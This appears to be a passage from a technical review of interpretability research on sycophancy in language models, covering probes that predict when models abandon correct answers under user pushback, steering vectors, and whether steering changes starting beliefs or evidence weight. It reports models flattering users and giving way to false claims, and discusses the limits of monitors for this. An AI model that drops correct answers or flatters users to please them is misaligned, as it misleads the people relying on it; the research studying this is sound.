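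Genadi and colleagues also analysed attention during the reply, comparing the 32 most predictive heads in Gemma with the 32 least predictive ones while the model wrote its apology and second answer. The predictive heads attended mainly to the later parts of the dialogue, including the user's objection and the model's own words of agreement. Such heads could help a model keep giving way once it has started, and steering them could interrupt this even if nothing before the reply had predicted that the model would give way.

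Using the same kind of probe at both positions makes the comparison cleaner. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) did this in *Sycophantic Anchors* with four models that reason in writing before they answer. A user shared a personal worry or uncertainty, asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. The researchers then looked for the sentences that committed the model to agreeing, which they call sycophantic anchors. They had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as an anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points.

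| Probe accuracy (%; guessing gives 50) | Last token of the prompt | End of the anchor sentence |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 55.1 | 72.9 |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 66.7 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 68.3 | 76.8 |

In all four models, the probe did better once the reasoning had begun. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reply and that the prompt does not determine it. Their figures support the first claim better than the second, since the earlier score of 68 per cent is well above guessing. The later scores may also be too high. In the 8B Llama, 1,462 anchor sentences came from only 101 conversations, and the random split could have put sentences from the same conversation in both the training and test data.

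They also tested whether the words alone predicted whether the model would give way. The probe beat a classifier based on word frequencies by 15.2 percentage points in the Llama model but lost to it by 8.7 points in Falcon. A monitor for Falcon would therefore have done better using the text than the activations.

The blog post *Activation Steering With Mean Response Probes* (2025) reports a smaller comparison, which found a smaller gap. In Qwen3 0.6B, probes reached 67.0 per cent accuracy at the last prompt token, 68.5 per cent at the last reply token and 73.5 per cent when they averaged over the whole reply. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 60 per cent. With about 200 test examples, these differences are only suggestive.

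Even before the user objects, it seems possible to predict to some extent whether a model will give way. Lee tried to predict which correct answers Qwen3 4B and OLMo 2 7B would later drop. The probability a model assigned to its chosen option was a good predictor, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80. Adding a probe on the activations just before the first answer raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs. The probe alone never clearly outperformed the probability.

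In the working formula, most of this advance warning comes from the starting belief. The probe's small addition could reflect a difference in evidence weight or just a better estimate of the same starting belief. Lee asked which questions a model would give way on, while Aamir and Bin Adil asked which kinds of pushback would succeed on a given question. Their comparison removes differences in confidence between questions, but that doesn't fully explain their low scores, because comparing conversations across questions gave only 0.563 in Qwen 1.5B and 0.583 in Llama 1B.

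### A detector that reads flattery

A third study, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026), reports accuracy almost as high as Genadi and colleagues', and it clearly tests finished replies. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B's replies to users who described themselves and their opinions before asking a multiple-choice question. They had the model rewrite each reply three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less sycophantic, which made seven levels from −3 to +3.

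They then passed the activations at layer 19 through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few of 65,536 features. They kept the features whose average activation never fell either as the replies became more sycophantic or as they became more hostile, and trained simple classifiers on these "cascading" features to tell levels −3, 0 and +3 apart. The best classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time on the original set of topics, and between 98.3 and 100 per cent on three new sets. Language models acting as judges were right 54 to 64 per cent of the time on the original set.

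The task was easier than it sounds. One reply at level +3 addresses the user as "MOST SUPREME AND EXQUISITE LIAM", while one at level −3 accuses him of being unable to think critically. Ordinary probes on the residual stream scored between 94.5 and 97.3 per cent at every layer the researchers tried, from the 5th to the 29th of 32, as one would expect if the wording showed the difference. The judges' low scores are also hard to interpret. One of the judge models rated the supposedly neutral replies 6.0 on average on a separate scale from −10 to +10, so a judge that called them sycophantic was marked wrong for a defensible answer.

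Bohacek and colleagues checked what their features track by having a language model rate each reply on seven traits. The features' total activation had a correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery and 0.71 with over-eagerness. Its correlation was 0.03 with both conforming to the user's beliefs and failing to correct false assumptions, no better than that of randomly chosen features. Replies at level +3 even conformed less to users' beliefs than neutral replies did, with an average rating of 0.96 out of 4 compared with 1.56.

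Setting some of these features to zero lowered a separate sycophancy score to 0.33, as good as the best prompt, so the features influence how the model writes. But a model can abandon a correct answer politely and without praise, and these results give no evidence that the detector would flag this.

### What a predictive probe has to show

A probe meant to predict a model's behavior should read activations no later than the last token of the prompt, and its labels should come from what the model then writes unaided. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how models respond to conflicts between values, meets both conditions. It had only 100 examples, each with 8,192 activation values, so a probe could fit them perfectly even if there was no signal. The researchers therefore tested the probe only on examples it had not seen, chose its settings without using those examples, and reran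 the whole analysis 200 times per layer with shuffled labels.

Choosing the best layer can inflate a score in the same way. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) warns that the best of 29 layers looks good by chance, so each shuffled run must also repeat the layer search. Lee found that picking the best layer after seeing the results added about 0.02 to the AUROC, a substantial bias when the probe's real contribution is 0.04 to 0.06.

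The probe also has to beat simpler predictors, such as the wording of the prompt and the model's own confidence, which is an obvious candidate given Lee's results. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier that only counted words in the prompts recovered the labels with an AUROC of 0.993. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar control based on short sequences of letters. This check is very important in pushback experiments, because conversations about the same question may differ only in how the user objects. The 0.778 in Qwen 7B would be stronger evidence for the probe if a classifier given only the user's words scored much lower.

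A null result also needs checks. Aamir and Bin Adil used a direction for the presence of pushback as their control. It appeared in the first layers, where the prompt's length and format are enough to reveal pushback. Its perfect score shows that the procedure can find an obvious difference, but not that it would find a subtle one. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that its successful control shows sensitivity only to the kinds of content it tested. One of its control scores rose from 0.39 to 0.75 as the number of training situations grew from about 218 to 852. A stronger control would be to add a weak signal of known size to the activations and check whether the procedure recovers it.

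The labels can be wrong. For the November study, one author regraded 200 conversations by hand and agreed with the language model's grade in 81 per cent of them. Running the models with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed the outcome of about one conversation in ten. Errors of this kind make a real signal harder to detect and limit the score that even a perfect probe could reach.

A probe used as an alarm needs a fixed threshold as well as a good AUROC. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a probe on replies to users who suggested a wrong answer in their question, then applied it to replies after pushback. The researchers supplied these replies themselves, so this tested detection, not prediction. The probe still ranked the replies well, with an AUROC of 0.79 on one group of questions and 0.82 on another, but its old threshold no longer worked. Anyone using such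 a probe as an alarm would have to reset the threshold for each kind of pressure, using labelled examples of that pressure.

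## Is there one direction for deference, or several?

If a model had one general readiness to defer, a direction found from one kind of deference should detect and steer the others too. Researchers test this in two ways. They try a probe or steering vector on a kind of deference that played no part in building it, and they compare the directions themselves by their cosine similarity:

> cosine similarity of v and w = (v · w) ÷ (length of v × length of w)

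A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions point the same way, 0 means that they are perpendicular, and −1 means that they are opposite. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions in it usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

### Facts and opinions in two models

In neuropsychology, if one brain injury impairs speech but spares comprehension and another does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different processes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applies this test, called double dissociation, to two kinds of sycophancy. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view and the assistant takes a more neutral position. In both, the user then objects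 with a stock phrase such as "No, that's false", and the model under test writes the next reply.

For each model and each kind of conversation, they collected 500 cases in which the model gave way and 500 in which it held firm. They trained probes and computed difference-in-means directions from the residual stream at the end of the reply.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
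| AUROC, trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine of the factual and opinion directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, steering with factual / opinion direction (points) | 68 / 64 | 22 / 11 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, steering with opinion / factual direction (points) | 80 / 82 | 59 / 19 |

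Factual sycophancy and sycophancy about opinions appear to share a representation in Gemma but not in Llama, so a conclusion drawn from one model alone wouldn't hold for the other. The models differ in size, architecture and training, and we can't tell which of these caused the difference. A claim that language models represent deference in one way therefore needs evidence from many models, but most results in this field come from two to five. A monitor trained on factual sycophancy would also work on opinions in Gemma, but would do little better than guessing in Llama.

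Even in Llama, the dissociation is incomplete. Steering with the opinion direction had half as much effect on factual sycophancy as steering with the factual direction, although their cosine similarity is slightly negative. Baez and colleagues don't report a control that steers with random directions, so this effect may not be specific to sycophancy.

Similar wording may partly explain why Gemma appears to have one direction for deference on both facts and opinions. A classifier given only the words of the replies reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual conversations and 0.91 on its opinion ones, almost as good as the probes. In the published examples of both kinds, the replies that give way tell users they are right to challenge Gemma or push back, and the replies that hold firm use "Okay, I understand you disagree". A probe that detected these phrases would transfer well between facts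 and opinions. Training the word classifier on one kind of conversation and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer comes from wording, but Baez and colleagues report its scores only within each kind.

Gemma also isn't equally persuadable on facts and opinions, even though it has a shared direction for both. Leaving out unclear replies, Gemma gave way in 74 per cent of the factual conversations and 26 per cent of the opinion ones. Llama, which has separate directions, gave way in 34 per cent of the factual conversations and 44 per cent of the opinion ones. Gemma's direction seems to represent whether a reply gives in, which is a first-order property, rather than how easily the model gives in.

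Transfer across topics can also fall between these two extremes. Raj (2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*) built sycophancy directions from questions about language-processing research and from political questions, then tested each on the other topic in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering moved the answers the intended way in 14 of 16 cases. Directions that clearly worked on their own topic kept a median of 46.5 per cent of that effect on the other topic.

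### Agreement, truth and praise

A model can also defer by flattering the user, and not every agreement is deference. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three behaviours using arithmetic and simple facts that the models reliably knew. They call it sycophantic agreement when the model agrees with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement when the user believes it is 6. Sycophantic praise is a remark such as "You are brilliant", whatever answer the model gives with it. For each behaviour, they built a difference-in-means direction between the responses that showed it and all the others.

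In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern.

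Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered along each direction at every layer. The table gives the average change in the behaviour they were steering, followed by the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Change (points) | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
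| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement, and it fits Bohacek and colleagues' finding that their detector of flattery did not track conformity to the user's beliefs. The separation between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose a model represents only two things about a response: whether it agrees with the user, along a vector a, and whether it is true, along a perpendicular vector t. With equal numbers of true and false agreements and disagreements, the differences in means are:

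> genuine agreement direction ∝ a + t
>
> sycophantic agreement direction ∝ a − t
>
> cosine = (|a|² − |t|²) ÷ (|a|² + |t|²)

Before the model has computed whether the response is true, t is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine falls to 0 once t is as long as a. The measured cosine of 0.07 would require t to be 93 per cent as long as a.

The same two vectors would also produce the selective steering. Adding a − t pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. If the user's claim is false, both pushes favour endorsing it, but if the claim is true, they cancel out. Sycophantic agreement would therefore rise while genuine agreement stayed the same, as Vennemeyer and colleagues observed. Their results rule out a single agreement feature that operates regardless of truth, but not a shared tendency to agree combined with a separate representation of what is true.

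The effects were much smaller on harder questions. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 30B endorsed the user's misinformation 49.8 per cent of the time without steering. Steering along the sycophantic agreement direction, at eight times the strength used in the simpler tests, lowered this to 45.3 or raised it to 52.7 per cent. Genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points.

### Ready-made characters against a purpose-built vector

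If deference were part of a broader character trait, a direction for scepticism should reduce it, even if that direction was built without sycophancy in mind. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Playing Devil's Advocate* using a published library of role vectors. Each vector is a model's average activation while it plays a role, such as sceptic or judge, minus its average activation as the default assistant. For comparison, they used Panickssery and colleagues' method to build a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 labelled pairs.

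They tested both kinds of vector on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Their main measure was the log-probability of the answer matching the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. Without steering, this preference for agreeing averaged 1.01 in Gemma 2 27B, which chose the matching answer 59.7 per cent of the time, and 3.00 in Qwen 3 32B, which chose it 84 per cent of the time.

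| Change from steering | Gemma: preference | Gemma: agreeing answers (points) | Qwen: preference | Qwen: agreeing answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

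On average, the three role vectors had 68 per cent of the purpose-built vector's effect on preference in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen. Measured by changed answers, the figures were 103 per cent in Gemma and 62 per cent in Qwen. The judge vector accounts for much of the gap between Qwen's two figures. It more than halved Qwen's average preference for agreeing but changed few answers, as would happen if it made the model less decided about everything. Random vectors had a similar but smaller effect in Qwen, and their effects varied so much that those of the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

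A role's name does not reliably indicate what its vector does. The scientist and contrarian vectors also reduced sycophancy in both models, but in Qwen they did so when Kelkar and colleagues steered away from the role, and the team left both vectors out of the averages. Steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, pacifist or collaborator did not reliably make it more sycophantic. Gemma's judge vector was closer to its peacekeeper vector (cosine 0.65) than to its sceptic or devil's advocate vectors.

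A model that disagreed with everything would also score well on this test. Kelkar and colleagues therefore gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With either the sceptic or the judge vector, Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, it did so 13 times, and the other three replies were unclear. Sixteen claims are too few to show that steering is safe, because a model that got 17 per cent of such claims wrong would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. The claims were also easy, such as whether water is a chemical element, and a single AI grader marked the replies knowing which vector had produced each.

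### Why a low cosine does not prove separate mechanisms

The role vectors all had cosines between −0.17 and 0.17 with the sycophancy vector. This small overlap cannot explain their success. In Gemma, the cosines for the three critical roles were zero or slightly positive, so any overlap should have made the model more sycophantic. In Qwen, they were negative but no lower than about −0.11, so the overlap should have produced at most about a tenth of the sycophancy vector's effect. The role vectors must work mainly through components that don't overlap with the sycophancy vector, though those components could still act on the same later process.

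For a small push, the effect of steering on a model's preference is approximately:

> change in preference ≈ strength × (sensitivity · direction)

The sensitivity is a vector showing how much the preference changes for a small movement along each dimension at that layer. Suppose it points halfway between two perpendicular directions, whose cosine is 0. Steering along either one still has 71 per cent of the largest possible effect, and both effects pass through the same later layers.

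The same problem affects directions used for reading. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), two directions both separated real from fake examples almost perfectly, but their cosine was only 0.11. Estimation errors can also lower a cosine. In Llama 3.3 70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared directions built from arithmetic and from general claims. Their cosine was 0.68 at the last token of the response but −0.12 two tokens earlier. The directions also detected the behaviours poorly at the earlier position, so the low cosine there is weak evidence of how the model represents those behaviours.

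Raj tested whether the cosine between two behaviours' directions predicts how steering along one changes the other. For seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, Raj steered along one behaviour's direction and measured each of the others, which gave 1,176 comparisons across four models and seven depths. The correlation between the cosine and the resulting change was 0.29, and the correlation between their absolute values was 0.04, so the cosine weakly predicted whether another behaviour would increase or decrease and barely predicted by how much.

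Interventions give better evidence. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) studied steering vectors that made models take more or fewer risks in two simple games. Some vectors came from the models' own choices and others from instructions to take or avoid risks. Removing the instruction directions from a choice vector before adding it left 92 per cent of its effect, but removing them from the model's activations at every layer left only 40 per cent. Vectors that barely overlapped where they were added still depended on shared directions in later layers, although removing directions at every layer may also damage the model's ability to answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tries to delete the component that its yielding and updating directions share, but this need not make their effects independent,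 for the same reason.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) treats near-perpendicular directions as weak evidence of independence and uses a stricter test, adding one direction while continuously removing the other from the residual stream. The added direction kept its effect in three of four comparisons, which supports some independence. However, passing such a test shows only that a direction can be used to control the model's behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that saying the model represents a concept is a further claim, because it means the model itself uses that concept to produce its behaviour.

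### Does a more open character update more?

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Openness and agreeableness sound close to persuadability, but steering a model towards them might only change how it describes itself or make its tone warmer.

Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment shows how large this gap can be. Besides the choice and instruction vectors, they built vectors from descriptions of people as risk-takers or with Big Five traits such as "open-minded, imaginative, curious". They added the vectors to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured both questionnaire answers and choices in the games. The description vectors had a clearly larger effect than random vectors in 31 of 40 comparisons on the questionnaires, but in none of 40 on the games. Vectors built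 from the models' own choices changed the choices in all 16 comparisons and had little effect on the questionnaires. By combining the two kinds of vector, they could make a model report more caution while it took more risks.

This result means that a higher openness score on a questionnaire is poor evidence of greater persuadability. It doesn't show that an openness vector would fail, because risk-taking is not belief updating. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had already reported a gap between self-description and behaviour when researchers set personality by prompt. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that models fine-tuned towards a trait did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but less well when they responded to described situations. Steering doesn't always change questionnaire answers either. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), it shifted a model's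 choices between personality statements, but not when the prompt also described a character.

Trait vectors can affect task performance as well as tone. In *Steer2Adapt*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined directions for all five traits to improve models' reasoning. They used a few examples from each task to choose how much of each direction to add, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on a coding test rose from 59.1 to 72.3. Because they chose the mixture to raise the score, we can't tell from the gain what openness or agreeableness does alone. *Steer2Adapt* measured task performance, and none of these steering studies measured how far a belief moved when new evidence arrived.

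The studies that did measure revision set the trait in the prompt. When Bilgin and colleagues assigned models more open-mindedness, the models changed their beliefs more, whether the new argument had won or lost an earlier debate, so the instruction made them readier to accept weaker arguments as well as stronger ones. In *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), simulated reviewers revised their ratings after a discussion. The researchers calculated each reviewer's receptivity from its agreeableness and neuroticism, and more receptive reviewers revised their ratings further. But the prompt specified how receptive each reviewer should be, so the result shows that the model followed the instruction, not that agreeableness by itself makes a model update more.

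Whether a model plays a character can affect its sycophancy more than which character it plays. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, agreeable characters were more sycophantic than disagreeable ones, but the average sycophancy rate across 275 characters was 5 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the default assistant. More than 99 per cent of the characters, including nearly all the agreeable ones, were less sycophantic than the assistant. Part of the drop could come from the scoring, which looked for set words and patterns of agreement that a character with its own way of speaking might not use.

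## Does steering change the weight given to evidence, or only the starting belief?

A steered model that yields to objections less often may be giving them less weight, or it may start out more confident in its answer. Bigelow and colleagues, who offer the most developed theory, argue that steering changes the starting belief, while the text in the prompt supplies the evidence.

Their theory is one of several Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or manner from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. On these accounts, a model learns about many kinds of text and speaker during training, and each example in the prompt is evidence about which kind should come next.

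### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions about traits, each asking whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fits the trait is Yes for half of the questions and No for the other half, so a general preference for Yes cannot be mistaken for the trait. Each prompt contained up to 128 example questions, answered as someone with the trait would answer them, followed by a new question. The researchers recorded the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave the fitting answer to the new question. They also built a difference-in-means direction for each trait and added it at one layer, at varying strengths. They chose traits that the model tended to deny, so the examples counted against its starting belief.

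Their formula for the result has two parts, one for steering and one for examples:

> log-odds of the fitting answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, and m is the steering strength, which is negative when the researchers subtract the direction. b is the starting belief without steering, and a is how far one unit of steering moves it. γ sets how much the examples count, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. If the nth example adds an amount proportional to n^(−α), the first N examples together add an amount roughly proportional to N^(1−α).

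In the working formula, a·m + b is the starting belief, and γ combines the evidence weight with the strength of a single example. So if γ changes while the examples stay the same, the evidence weight has changed. According to the theory, steering does not change γ.

### Why adding a vector shifts the log-odds by a constant

Suppose that the model's belief in a trait is linear in its activation v, so that the log-odds equal w·v + c for some fixed vector w and constant c. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, where d is the trait's direction:

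> log-odds after steering = w·(v + m·d) + c = (w·v + c) + m(w·d)

The bracket on the right is the log-odds without steering. The other term is the shift, which is the same for every prompt because it does not contain v. The number w·d is the a in the formula above. Examples in the prompt change v, and steering does not alter how much those changes affect the log-odds.

This derivation applies to a direction that encodes an answer, so it doesn't rule out steering the evidence weight. Suppose a model stored its evidence weight g along some other direction, and later layers multiplied g by the strength of the evidence, E. Adding m to g would change the log-odds from b + gE to b + gE + mE, and the extra term grows with the strength of the evidence. A constant vector could therefore make a model more or less persuadable if the model has such a direction and the vector points along it. There is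 no particular reason to expect this of vectors built by contrasting two answers, or agreement with disagreement.

### Telling a shift from a change of slope

With a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are m − 4 + √N. The table gives the log-odds for several steering strengths, and for an unsteered model with γ doubled.

| Examples (N) | √N | No steering | m = 1 | m = −1 | m = 2 | γ doubled |
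|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The crossover is the number of examples at which the two answers are equally likely and the log-odds are 0. It is 16 without steering, 9 with m = 1 and 25 with m = −1. Steering with m = 2 and doubling γ both reduce it to 4, so the crossover alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ in a plot of log-odds against √N, where steering produces a line parallel to the original, while doubling γ produces one that starts at the same point as the original and rises twice as steeply.

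Probabilities would be misleading here, as with extreme starting beliefs. The first four examples raise the probability of the fitting answer from 0.02 to 0.12 without steering and from 0.12 to 0.50 with m = 2, but the log-odds rise by exactly 2 in both cases.

The difference matters most when the model sees many examples. Steering with m = −1 delays the crossover from 16 examples to 25, whereas halving γ would delay it to 64. Strengthening the starting belief delays the crossover a little but doesn't change how quickly the model's belief shifts as examples accumulate.

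### How well the formula fits

For each trait, Bigelow and colleagues measured Llama at 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples, and averaged over 100 random sets of examples in each case. They fitted the four constants to part of this grid and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. It was also 0.98 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B, and a check on Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.98. The formula also predicts where the crossover should come:

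> N at the crossover = [−(a·m + b) ÷ γ]^(1/(1−α))

These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual crossovers in Llama and Gemma, and 0.91 in Qwen. The formula also worked on a task whose examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96). It did less well on traits that Llama already tended to endorse (0.87).

This is strong evidence that a constant shift describes most of what steering did, but weaker evidence that the slope stayed exactly the same. After many examples, the probability is close to 1 at every steering strength, so much of the grid is easy to predict. Bigelow and colleagues did not report a fit in which γ could vary with m, which would have directly tested whether the slope changed.

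Averaging also distorts the slope. For example, if two questions have starting beliefs of −6 and −2 in log-odds, and both rise by 1 for each unit of √N, the average of their probabilities rises from 0.50 to 0.61 between 16 and 25 examples. That is an increase of only 0.45 in log-odds, less than half the increase for either question. A vector that affected some questions more than others could change the averaged slope without changing the evidence weight on any of them.

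Besides failing in Phi-4-mini, steering follows the formula only within a limited range of strengths. In Llama, its effect was regular for m between −3 and 3 on three of the trait sets, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Far outside those ranges, the probability drifted back to 0.5 regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. This breakdown in the model's answers would appear as a flat line on a plot of log-odds, and could be mistaken for the model giving no weight to evidence. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a limit, since strong steering eventually makes a model's predictions concentrate on a few tokens. A flatter line is therefore evidence of greater rigidity only if the model still answers sensibly.

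All these vectors represent traits, and none was built from differences in persuadability, which is the largest gap for this report. The evidence also varied only in the number of examples, not in the quality of arguments.

### The same test on decisions to act

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated slope from shift in a different setting. Their 1,880 questions describe a situation and a tool, and ask whether using the tool would be wise. A humidifier improves a very dry room and makes a dangerously wet one worse. A fixed rule scores each case from −3 to 3 by how much closer the tool brings things to normal, so the strength of the evidence is known in advance. They then fitted each model's share of Yes answers to a curve:

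> log-odds of Yes = slope × (score − crossing point)

The slope measures the model's sensitivity to the evidence. The crossing point, or criterion, is the score at which the model becomes more likely to answer Yes than No. The starting log-odds of Yes, at a score of zero, equal the negative of the slope times the criterion.

To see what steering had done, the researchers trained four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their own steered copies. Separately, they trained the same four models on the correct answers. The table shows results on new questions.

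| | Slope: original | Slope: copying steered model | Slope: trained on answers | Start: original | Start: copying steered model | Start: trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | −1.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

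Copying a steered model moved the starting point in all four cases. It did not significantly change the slope, although the results for Qwen3 8B and Mistral do not rule out a change. Training on correct answers made every slope steeper, but this gain did not carry over reliably to other tests of when to act. The models therefore seem to have become better at this kind of question without becoming more responsive to evidence in general.

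The slopes stayed steady partly because Dong and colleagues chose steering strengths that left sensitivity close to its original value. Their comparison with a much cruder method is better evidence that steering changes only the starting belief. They added a constant to the score of the answer token, which can only shift the log-odds, and this did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test.

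The slopes need careful interpretation because they mostly reflect one jump near zero. Models responded to whether the tool helped but hardly at all to how much. None answered Yes reliably more often at a score of 3 than at 1. Counting answers is also a weaker test than measuring probabilities. For example, a model with a starting belief of −2 and an evidence weight of 1 says Yes once the evidence exceeds 2. If its evidence weight halves, it needs evidence above 4. Someone who saw only its answers could mistake this change for greater reluctance to say Yes.

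Stating a base rate, the textbook way to change a starting belief, has a similar effect. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the researchers raised the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 per cent. Excluding comparisons where the models already gave almost the same answer every time, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 remaining comparisons and sensitivity in only 3.

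Steering can also reduce sensitivity, but this may simply be because it damages the model. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes a model that assesses hazards from images and text. Steering it along a direction for fear lowered its criterion for reporting danger from 1.35 to −0.16, making it much more likely to report danger, and lowered its sensitivity from 1.52 to 1.03. Steering the opposite way raised the criterion and cut sensitivity to about zero. If the direction controlled how the model uses evidence, steering one of the two ways should have improved sensitivity. Steering towards fear still raised the model's overall score, because 37 of the 65 test cases were dangerous and the model had previously reported danger too rarely.

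### What a fall in sycophancy may mean

A vector that lowers sycophancy could do so by making the model more likely to disagree with any claim. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) checked for this in Llama 3 8B by giving the model both sides of each topic in separate conversations. The model agreed with a user who said cats are better than dogs, and also with a user who said dogs are better than cats. On factual topics, such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed only with the true side. Buchan then steered the model along the average difference between its activations when disagreeing and when agreeing.

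Agreement on the topics where the model had sided with everyone started at 93 per cent and fell by 89 per cent of that value. Agreement with true statements started at 96 per cent and fell by 14 per cent. The vector made the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round, so its effect was not specific to sycophancy. Buchan also concludes that the vector did not push the model uniformly towards disagreement, because two groups with similar starting rates reacted so differently.

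That second conclusion does not follow if steering shifts every belief by the same amount in log-odds. Twenty sampled replies per statement cannot distinguish starting log-odds of 4 from 8, since both produce agreement nearly every time. A constant shift of −5 would reduce the first to a probability of 0.27 and the second only to 0.95. Llama's starting belief may be much stronger about the Earth than about cats, and measuring the probabilities of its Yes and No tokens would test whether this explains the gap.

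*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that sycophantic models give a user's unsupported claim too much weight, which implies that a cure should lower that weight. The researchers found that steering and cautionary prompts made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B adopt fewer claims from users, and also fewer from sources described as reliable. The two reductions were strongly correlated (0.90). Either a lower weight on evidence or a stronger attachment to the original answer would produce this pattern. The researchers recognise that models differ in how firmly they hold their first answers, and reason that comparing a model with itself removes this problem. But that works only if steering doesn't change the starting belief, which is uncertain.

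In a separate experiment from the same paper, sources had a stated record of accuracy, and models followed the more accurate sources more often. Repeating this experiment with and without steering could settle the question by showing whether steering lowers the log-odds of adopting a claim by the same amount at every level of accuracy, or by more as the source becomes more reliable.

### Has anyone steered the slope itself?

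No published study appears to have shown that steering changes the weight a model gives to evidence. The nearest claim is in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, which reports raising and lowering Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivity to details of a moral dilemma, such as whether the people in danger are strangers or family. The researchers built a direction from the difference that such details make to the activations. They added or subtracted this direction on the version of the dilemma with the details, then compared the result with the unsteered version without the details.

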